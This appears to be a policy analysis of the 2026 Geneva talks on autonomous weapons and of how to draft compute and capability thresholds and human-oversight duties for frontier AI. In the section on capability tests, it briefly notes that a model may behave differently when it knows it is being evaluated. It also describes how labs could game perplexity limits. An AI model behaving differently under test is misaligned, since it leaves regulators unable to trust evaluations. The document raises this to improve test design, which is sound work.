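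On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Løvold cites the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls on AI weapons, though such a vote commits a government to little. At least 65 of the 163 were not among the 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted in November as open to a binding instrument.

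On 16 November, the day the Review Conference opened, Reuters reported that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose binding negotiations (Le Poidevin, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026). Russia then blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). This dispute was not about the meaning of autonomy.

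Much of the rest of the week took place behind closed doors, and Løvold's account of it relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. Løvold also favours a treaty, but the Associated Press reports the same broad outcome. Its story, published by CNA as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), attributes a "watered-down agreement" to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The table traces the mandate through the week.

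| Time | Wording under discussion | What had changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Schialer's proposal, which a clear majority backed |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Square brackets, which mark disputed text, around all the operative parts |
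| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then one without that presumption | Supporters gave up the commitment to a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No mention of binding force |
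| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" removed |

The disputed words all concern whether governments were writing law. None describes a weapon or a kind of human control. "Consider and formulate" came from the 2023 mandate, which UNODA (2025) reproduces, so using it again would have sent the experts back to a task they had just finished.

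Russia's objection to "negotiate" points especially strongly to a dispute over rules, because the draft it rejected at two in the morning already included the words "by consensus". Russia could have joined the negotiations, argued over every definition and vetoed the result, so a government worried only about unclear terms would have risked little by agreeing. Russia may have feared that negotiations would build support for a treaty that others could then conclude elsewhere, but that would still be an objection to the rule. Delegates also told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If that was true, nobody in the room could have resolved the objection by improving the wording.

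The word "elaborate" matters less than the reaction to it suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. The important difference is that the committee's mandate specified a convention, whereas the Geneva group will have the two years that Schialer proposed but no mandate for the protocol. Jurist reports that the group will draft the provisions first and then recommend whether the result should be binding.

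### How well the explanations fit

The opponents of binding rules did not change much once the group had a definition. In December 2021, when it had none, they included the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel, according to the journalist Jeremy Kahn's *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (2021). In September 2026, Reuters listed Russia, India and Türkiye as supporting the American preference for something closer to guidelines than a treaty. Britain's position had become less clear, as it asked for a mandate that built on the report and could command broad support, without specifying its legal form.

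Unclear concepts also cannot explain the change in the American position. In 2024 the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI. In 2025 it voted against a similar one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, and warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A new administration had taken office between the two votes, while the concepts had become no less clear.

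Some states are unwilling to sign even declarations that would require very little of them. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at a 2026 summit signed a declaration of shared principles on military AI, and that the United States and China did not. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that both powers are abandoning efforts to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare.

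But the resistance came from particular governments, some of them much less powerful than France, so "powerful states" is too broad a label. Britain, France and Germany signed that declaration, and France said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. China welcomed the September report and did not openly oppose a treaty.

Because the convention decides by consensus, resistance from Russia and the United States determined the outcome. Support for negotiations had been growing. Stop Killer Robots reports that 42 states jointly called for them in September 2025, while in September 2026 Brazil spoke for 47 and Algeria made a similar statement for the African parties. Ireland counted these states as a majority of the convention's members. They could have started negotiations in a forum that votes, but in Geneva they gave up one commitment after another overnight to keep Russia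 and the United States in the consensus.

They also chose to stay in that forum. South Africa warned against moving the talks elsewhere because it wanted states with different security interests in the same room. Brazil considered the convention the best path but said it could not wait indefinitely. Most supporters of a treaty therefore accept the veto to keep the states that hold it in the talks, and they could leave if they no longer thought this was worthwhile.

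The best explanation for the missing mandate is that a few governments were unwilling to negotiate, and the consensus rule allowed them to block one. Unclear concepts mattered less. They made it harder to agree on human control and on reviews of modified weapons, but they do not explain why governments refused to negotiate about those subjects.

### A definition accepted without prejudice

Governments agreed on a definition, but eleven weeks later they still could not agree to negotiate a treaty, so it appears that the definition cannot have been the obstacle.

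This inference needs some care because the governments had accepted the definition on terms that committed them to little. The experts recommended that the Review Conference endorse their conclusions "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Türkiye called the qualifiers in that recommendation essential to its consent, and said the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. Israel likewise stressed that the outcome did not prejudge the nature of the recommendations.

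A government can accept a definition on these terms even if it would oppose the same wording in a treaty. Paragraph 25 did not require anyone to stop using a weapon. A navy that was content for a working definition to cover its defence guns might object if the next article restricted everything the definition covered. The dispute over the concept may therefore have only paused, and governments may reopen it when they know what the definition will be used for.

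Even so, the September agreement is evidence against the claim that autonomous weapons are too poorly understood to define. Lower stakes make governments more willing to compromise, but they don't make a concept easier to understand. The chair's recorded understandings also settled specific points, such as that the definition depends on a system's capability rather than its purpose. If governments could agree on this when little depended on it but refuse when a rule does, they are objecting to the rule.

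The next two years will be a better test. If governments that praised the definition in September keep it while they argue about duties, the conceptual problem was largely solved. If they return to the "designed to" wording or ask for new exclusions as soon as someone proposes a binding restriction, part of the September agreement depended on the definition having no consequences.

### Three treaties that defined their weapons differently

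States have banned other hard-to-define weapons by treaty. Three of those treaties use different kinds of definition, and their membership depended more on what the main military powers were willing to give up than on how the weapons were defined.

| Treaty | How it defines the weapon | Position of the main military powers | Membership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blinding lasers protocol, 1995 | By what it is designed to do | Willing to give it up before wide deployment | More than 100 states, including the United States, Russia and China |
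| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | A broad category with technical exclusions | United States, Russia and China stayed out of the negotiations | About 110 states, with none of those three |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | By the purpose for which someone holds a chemical | United States and Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their stocks | 193 states; Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside |

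The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers bans only laser weapons designed to permanently blind the naked eye, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss that leaves vision worse than 20/200 on an eye chart. Armies could keep their laser range-finders and target designators, and could still aim lasers at optical equipment if they took precautions. The Pentagon had opposed a ban but changed its policy in September 1995, and the parties adopted the protocol by consensus the next month.

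The narrow definition reduced the range of weapons the treaty covered without driving members away. It worked because the major armies did not depend on the banned weapon and could easily separate it from the lasers they wanted to keep. Autonomous weapons cannot be separated in this way, since the same drone can attack a target that a person chose or one it found itself.

**Cluster munitions.** Norway started separate talks on cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to agree to negotiate on them. The resulting convention defines a cluster munition broadly, as one designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It then excludes several kinds, including munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct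 mechanism and an electronic self-deactivation feature.

Drafts of the definition began with the broad category and left a space for exceptions, so governments that wanted to keep a weapon had to argue for it. This method suits drafters because a weapon's owner usually knows the most about it. It also meant the exclusions were stated openly, so an engineer can check a particular shell against them. The negotiating conference in Dublin could have decided by a two-thirds vote if consensus had failed, but it did not need to.

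The drawback was that the largest users and producers, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, stayed out of the convention. When the United States supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, neither country broke it, because neither had joined. The exclusion also matters for autonomous weapons, because it protects artillery shells whose submunitions search the ground and attack a vehicle they detect. Such a shell appears to fit paragraph 25 if the crew has chosen only an area and a class of target.

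The CCW discussed cluster munitions until 2011, when about fifty states opposed a US-backed protocol that would have banned only those made before 1980. They thought it would weaken the stronger convention they already had. Requiring consensus can therefore stop a weak rule from undermining a strong one, as well as prevent strong rules from being adopted.

Chlorine can disinfect water or kill soldiers, so a list of banned substances would either have left out chemicals usable as weapons or been impossible for industry to accept. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A factory may hold chlorine for water treatment, but not far more than any waterworks could use.

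This purpose test avoids the main weakness of India's "designed to" wording, which outsiders could not easily check. A toxic chemical is covered unless its owner has a permitted purpose that fits the amount held, and inspectors can compare declarations with what they find in the plant. A drafter who wants a purpose test for autonomous weapons should copy both the default coverage and the inspections, but inspection would be much harder because software has no physical quantity to compare with its declared purpose.

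The convention became possible when the two largest owners of chemical weapons decided to give up their stocks. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of them, and in 1991 the United States dropped its demand to keep a small reserve until every state with chemical weapons had joined. Governments then accepted a definition broad enough to cover many chemicals used in civilian industry. Verifying compliance requires an expensive inspection system, and four states remain outside the convention. Near-universal membership has not guaranteed compliance either, as Syria showed by using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013.

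Negotiators completed both the chemical convention and the laser protocol in bodies that worked by consensus, so the consensus rule does not prevent a treaty when the main powers want one or can accept it. Three cases cannot prove a general pattern, but they fit the evidence from 2026, when the mandate failed because particular governments opposed what it would lead to.

### Ambiguity that somebody can resolve

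Drafters often leave a term vague on purpose so that governments with incompatible views can accept the same text. The Geneva group's 2023 mandate left the legal form of an instrument vague in this way, and three years of useful work followed.

The chemical convention also has a deliberate ambiguity. It permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement but does not specify which ones. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Countries could still dispute whether the exception covered such agents until 2021, when the parties voted, over Russia's opposition, that using them as aerosols is not legitimate law enforcement. The ambiguity had lasted for decades, but the treaty was already in force, and its members had a procedure for narrowing the exception without unanimity.

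The November mandate defers its main question to a body where any government can again block an answer. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had judged the September text a sufficient basis for negotiations despite its omissions, and supporters of a treaty can still use the text for that purpose. But a drafter who leaves something vague should also specify who will settle it, by when and by what majority. If opponents reject every such procedure, they probably want more than a delay.

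### When a demand for a definition is a delay

A government that sincerely wants a term defined will usually offer a definition. India and Singapore both proposed wording for paragraph 25, and the problem each wanted to solve is clear even if one disagrees with the wording. Israel wanted to delete the predictability terms as unclear but offered no alternative. Whether a government offers wording is useful but not conclusive evidence of sincerity, because a skilled delegation can delay a text by repeatedly proposing amendments, and a small delegation may have a real concern but no lawyer to draft wording for it.

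A government's actions after it gets its definition are more informative. The United States praised the September definition, then named further questions that needed time. One was when a modified weapon needs another review, although the United States had rejected the draft paragraph on such reviews. France, which was ready to negotiate, also listed reviews of modified weapons as unresolved, so the United States may not have been raising the question to stall, though it looks that way.

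The two governments differed over whether experts had to finish this work before negotiations could start. Norway pointed out that the negotiators of the CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war had held expert meetings alongside the talks. The ICRC also wanted states to resolve outstanding issues during negotiations, without using those issues "as a reason to delay" the negotiations further. If a government insists that every term be settled first, a chair can ask which provisions depend on the unsettled terms and start with the other provisions.

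The chair can also ask the government what rule it would accept if it got the definition it wanted. Singapore has partly answered this. It doubts that a binding instrument would be effective without the states that have significant capabilities, so new wording would satisfy Singapore only if it also brought those states in. Türkiye has ruled out using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty, so drafters need not try to persuade it with a better definition. If a government will not name any rule it would accept under any definition, drafters have no reason to delay the text for it.

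## Writing capability thresholds for frontier AI

People who write rules for frontier AI seldom need everyone's consent. A legislative majority can pass a law over objections, leave the details to an agency, and amend the law a year later if it works badly. The parties to the CCW can do these things only when no delegation objects. They are also writing rules for themselves, whereas AI companies can lobby legislators but don't vote on the rules that govern them.

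Any lesson from the Geneva talks for AI rules is an inference by analogy, because the talks did not test rules for AI models. The inference is fairly strong for wording, because "designed to" and "without human intervention" leave the same gaps in a statute as in a treaty. It is weaker for politics, because a legislature with a majority can usually define a term that diplomats had to leave vague. The nearest AI counterpart to the Geneva talks is a voluntary agreement between companies, such as the one OpenAI proposed in November 2026, because any company can refuse to join.

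### What the existing thresholds measure

Lawmakers have mostly relied on compute thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies' safety policies mostly use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines a description of capability with a numerical threshold. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since nobody can measure this directly, Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark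 results and the number of users. It can change the threshold unless the Parliament or the member states object.

California's SB 53, a 2025 frontier AI transparency law, sets a higher compute threshold and includes no power of designation. The National Law Review explains that a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that the most demanding duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the California Assembly's analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers that meet only the compute test publish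 a simpler report.

The revenue test measures which companies can afford the paperwork, a fair concern for a legislature but one that has little to do with danger. An earlier California Assembly analysis, from July 2025, put the threshold at $100 million and cited the burden on smaller startups as the reason for it.

New York's RAISE Act uses similar tests. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered cheaper models trained on a frontier model's output, a technique known as distillation, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the bill that December brought the law closer to California's, partly by adopting the $500 million revenue test. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

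| Rule | What brings a model under it | What that measures | Who can move the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | Input, as a sign of ability | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Input and company size | State legislature |
| Company safety frameworks | A described ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon | Ability | The company |

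The EU law regulates many applications, such as software that screens job applicants, by their intended purpose, but it defines a general-purpose model by what the model can do. California's definition of a foundation model requires it to be "designed for generality of output", which raises the same difficulty as India's "designed to" proposal for paragraph 25 of the Geneva report. The European wording is safer, because under California's a company could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, say that it designed the model only for programming, and argue that the law does not apply, even if the model also answers questions about chemistry.

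### How a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency rises about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *capabilities index*, researchers make such estimates by putting many models on a common scale of ability, adding data on how much compute each one used, and estimating statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

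The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower rate of one doubling every 16 months. The table shows how much compute a developer would need at each rate to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Years from now | Efficiency rises sixfold a year | Efficiency doubles every 16 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
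| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

At the faster rate, the training compute needed for the ability that California's threshold was meant to catch also falls below the EU's threshold after about fifteen months. At the slower rate, this takes more than four years. These estimates are averages, and some abilities may still need a very large training run. But even at the slower rate, if an ability first requires compute close to California's threshold, the requirement falls below that threshold almost at once.

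In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If Kaplan counts operations as the statute does, those were not frontier models under California law, and Anthropic did not have to publish the report that the law requires at release. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold.

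The threshold can also cover too much. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, points out that more developers will cross it as computing gets cheaper and investment grows. Some will have inefficient models that can do less than a competitor's smaller model.

A legislature might lower its threshold every year by formula. But if California cut its threshold sixfold in each of the next two years, the law would cover old models with modest abilities that were trained with older methods and 3 × 10^24 operations. Letting each model keep the threshold in force when its training began would avoid this. The formula would still depend on a guess about future efficiency, and the two estimates in the table differ twelvefold after two years.

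California instead chose annual review, under which its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the legislature can adopt a change, whereas earlier drafts would have let the attorney general adjust a definition. In 2024 the governor vetoed a bill, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, that would have let a state agency set the compute threshold by regulation. Under the present law, a change recommended in January 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, by which time the compute needed might have fallen sixfold again. California has thus given up part of a legislature's advantage over a treaty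 conference.

The California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act* lists three practical qualities the department must weigh: developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two because developers plan and pay for their computing in advance. It does less well on the third. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, so an outsider relying on them could have wrongly concluded that a model exceeded the threshold.

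One remedy is to ask cloud companies how much computing a developer has used. They can see roughly how much, though this would not help with a developer that owns its data centres. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 placed duties on compute providers as well as developers, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate only developers.

### Levels of ability in company frameworks

The companies' own frameworks define thresholds by the dangers a model could pose. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. Their thresholds typically concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication, and the automation of AI research. The companies commit to testing whether a model is approaching a threshold, which would require stronger safeguards.

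OpenAI's April 2025 framework had two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reached High in biology if it could give novices "meaningful" help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what 2021 tools offered. Anthropic's policy that year had one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons, and another for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Google DeepMind described "critical capability levels" in similar terms, including one for substantial help with damaging cyberattacks.

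Like "adequately" in the Geneva drafts on predictability, "meaningful" and "significantly" are open to interpretation, so the company decides how much help is too much. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 is better drafted because it fixes the baseline. If the company compared each model with the tools people already had, every release would raise the baseline for the next one. Five models in a row could then each add a little help without crossing the threshold, even if together they took a novice most of the way to a weapon. Anthropic's research threshold is also fairly concrete, since a company knows what it asks of its junior staff, but an outsider would have to trust the company's judgment of whether the model could replace those staff.

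SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they define and assess capability thresholds, but it does not set the thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. Publishing a threshold cannot show that it is set at the right level, and a company can comply by publishing a lenient one and keeping to it.

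California may go further. In November 2026, state advisers recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing, according to the Governor's statement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also proposed a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the statement describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input".

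If that phrase became the legal definition, a laboratory could easily avoid it. The laboratory could let its model plan, write and run the whole project, have an employee approve the plan, and truthfully report some human input. The Geneva definition had the same problem with the operator's token click. A better test would ask how much faster research goes with the model than without it, which is close to one of the measures Kaplan wants laboratories to track. A company could not avoid this test just by adding a little human input, although somebody would still have to choose the threshold.

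That speed-up is hard to measure, however. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. A law based on capability alone therefore depends on tests that may stop working for the strongest models.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

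*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed a measure that falls between input and ability. Before reinforcement learning, developers train a language model to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would score 0.69 in natural logarithms, the usual choice.

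According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

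Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects better methods. A laboratory that reaches 0.76 with a sixth of the operations gets the same score as one that used them all. Developers can also forecast perplexity from smaller training runs, so they would know before they crossed a limit.

But they might not know long in advance. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. That would give companies little time to agree on a limit and then on what would justify passing it. The acceleration is somewhat uncertain because, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI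 acknowledges that its test set is small.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections to using perplexity as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the supporting figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The most important objection is that perplexity does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. A perplexity limit would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, because GPT-4.5 predicted text better, even though it was the weaker model (137 against 149 on Anthropic's scale).

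Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's data supports this. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although they are almost three years apart and clearly not equally capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading laboratories, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because a company barred from improving its pretraining would spend more on everything else.

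Another objection, from Kaplan, is that this shift is itself dangerous. Anthropic considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce unintended behaviour, and it has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. If Anthropic is right, a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards the riskier stage. Whether pretraining is safer is debatable, but a drafter can avoid the problem by limiting both stages.

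The remaining objection is that companies could make their scores look worse without making their models weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur. An auditor would notice that at once, but subtler changes to the training data might be hard to tell from honest engineering.

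Even honest laboratories would get different numbers, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 100 for each. If one company's software divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other's into 170, the first model scores 0.77 and the second 0.59, so a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes this difference. The companies would also need to use the same text, since OpenAI measured its models on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared test set, which it would have to keep out of everyone's training data.

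Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. They want the proposal to restrict the search for better methods too. Otherwise companies would keep discovering improvements the limit forbids them to use, and anyone who broke the agreement or stole the research could catch up very quickly. They also note that Pachocki does not say who would judge whether the milestone has been reached.

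The November 2026 mandate in Geneva has the same gap. Five companies could all endorse "common limits" and then disagree about whether a new monitoring method was good enough, with each worried about a competitor's product. They have one advantage over the CCW's members, since four of them could go ahead without the fifth, but the fifth might then overtake them. An agreement of this kind should establish who will settle such disagreements before it sets a numerical threshold.

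### One clause written three ways

Suppose a legislature wants extra safeguards for models that could carry out serious cyberattacks. It could write the threshold as an amount of compute:

> A covered model is any model whose training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, used more than 10^26 operations.

It could describe the ability:

> A covered model is any model that can break into at least half of the regulator's test networks without human help.

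Or it could use compute to decide which models need a test, and the test to decide which models need safeguards:

> A developer must submit a model for testing if its training used more than 10^25 operations, or if the regulator has reasonable grounds to think that the model could break into half of the test networks without human help. A submitted model is covered unless the test shows that it cannot do this.

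Three invented models show how the wordings differ. A large laboratory trained Heron with efficient new methods. Plover is a big, rather inefficient model that translates and summarises documents. A small company built Wren cheaply by training it on a stronger model's answers. The percentages are the share of test networks that each model can really break into.

| Model | Operations | True ability | Compute only | Capability only | Compute trigger and test |
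| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heron | 4 × 10^25 | 60% | Escapes | Covered, if somebody tests it | Covered |
| Plover | 2 × 10^26 | 2% | Wrongly caught | Not covered | Tested, then released from the safeguards |
| Wren | 6 × 10^24 | 55% | Escapes | Covered, but perhaps nobody tests it | Escapes unless the regulator calls it in |

The compute clause gets all three wrong. It is still the easiest to apply, and it might have worked reasonably well before 2026, when the most dangerous models were usually also the largest. The legislature makes the only real decision when it sets the threshold, and the developer then counts the compute.

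The capability clause gets all three right on paper, but it works only if someone tests every model, including those of small companies that don't know the law might apply to them. A developer also cannot know before training whether its model will be covered. Being able to know this in advance was the first quality California asked its Department of Technology to consider. Whoever designs the test would in effect decide which models are covered. If that is the developer, the clause is not much stricter than a company framework.

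The combined clause requires Plover's developer only to have the model tested. Because crossing the trigger adds so little burden, the legislature can set the trigger low and accept that it will catch many harmless models. The two-tier approach to weapons allows a broad definition for the same reason. The trigger will still go out of date, so the regulator needs the power to lower it without a new law. If efficiency rises sixfold in a year, a developer could then match Heron with about 6.7 × 10^24 operations and stay below the trigger.

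"Can" also needs a definition. A model may fail because its safeguards make it refuse, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because they stopped after an hour. The test rules should therefore require a version with the safeguards off, the tools a skilled attacker would add, and a fixed budget for each network. Otherwise two honest laboratories could test Heron and report opposite results. Pachocki expects future models to be more aware of being evaluated, so a model may also do poorly because it behaves differently under test.

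A model can also fall below the line by chance. If the regulator tests on 20 networks, a model with Heron's true success rate of 60% will break into fewer than ten of them about 13% of the time. If the developer may submit three slightly different versions and rely on the lowest result, the probability that at least one falls below the line rises to about 34%, assuming the results are independent. The regulator can reduce this problem by using more networks and counting every attempt. It should also replace the networks regularly, because details of old ones will end up in training data. The test only has to be accurate near the line, so it does not have to measure how strong the very best models are, which is where METR has most trouble.

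The third clause covers a submitted model until the test clears it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for anyone who holds a toxic chemical. A slow regulator could then keep Plover under safeguards for months for no good reason. A deadline for the test would protect Plover's developer, and so would a right to appeal against being called in. Similarly, the EU lets developers ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

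Wren remains the hardest case. New York's original distillation rule might have covered it, if the stronger model was a frontier model and the training cost more than $5 million. California's legislature foresaw this problem but did not solve it. The findings in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Under the third clause, the regulator could act as soon as it had evidence about Wren, for example from a security firm that had seen criminals use it. But if the developer had already made Wren publicly downloadable, the safeguards would come too late for copies already downloaded.

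## Writing human oversight duties for frontier AI

A capability threshold determines which models a rule covers, but lawmakers must also decide what the people who build and use those models have to do. They often ask for human oversight. The most detailed statutory oversight requirement is Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses students, so it affects a frontier model only when someone builds the model into such a system.

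### Article 14 clause by clause

If a company sells recruitment software built on a frontier model and an employer uses it to rank applicants, the Act calls the company the provider and the employer the deployer. Under paragraph 1 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the software so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The purpose, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the employer to carry out.

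Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer, here a recruiter, must be able to do. The recruiter must understand what the software can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong, for example when it starts ranking everyone with a career break near the bottom. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, which means knowing whether a score of 62 is a probability, a percentile or neither. They must be free to ignore, override or reverse the ranking in any particular case. They must also be able to interrupt the software with a "stop" button, or something similar, that halts it in a safe state. This is easy in recruitment because applications can wait. If a system helps to balance a power grid, stopping it suddenly may be more dangerous than letting it run, so engineers also have to design a safe way for it to shut down.

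The paragraph also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest requirement, given how Patriot crews deferred to their computer. A provider could argue that a warning above the ranking, telling recruiters not to trust it blindly, is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats effective oversight, including this awareness, as not easily addressed by traditional compliance testing. A tester can check that the warning appears, but recruiters' attention after two hundred applications depends as much on their workload as on the software.

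The whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it requires the provider only to make oversight possible. The employer must carry it out under Article 26, which requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that governance specialists similarly stress that an overseer must know enough to sense when something is wrong. Authority is probably the easiest of the three requirements to fake. For example, a recruiter who is allowed to depart from the ranking but must justify every departure to a manager has a good reason to follow it.

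Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. An inspector can at least check how many people signed off. According to a recital to the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator.

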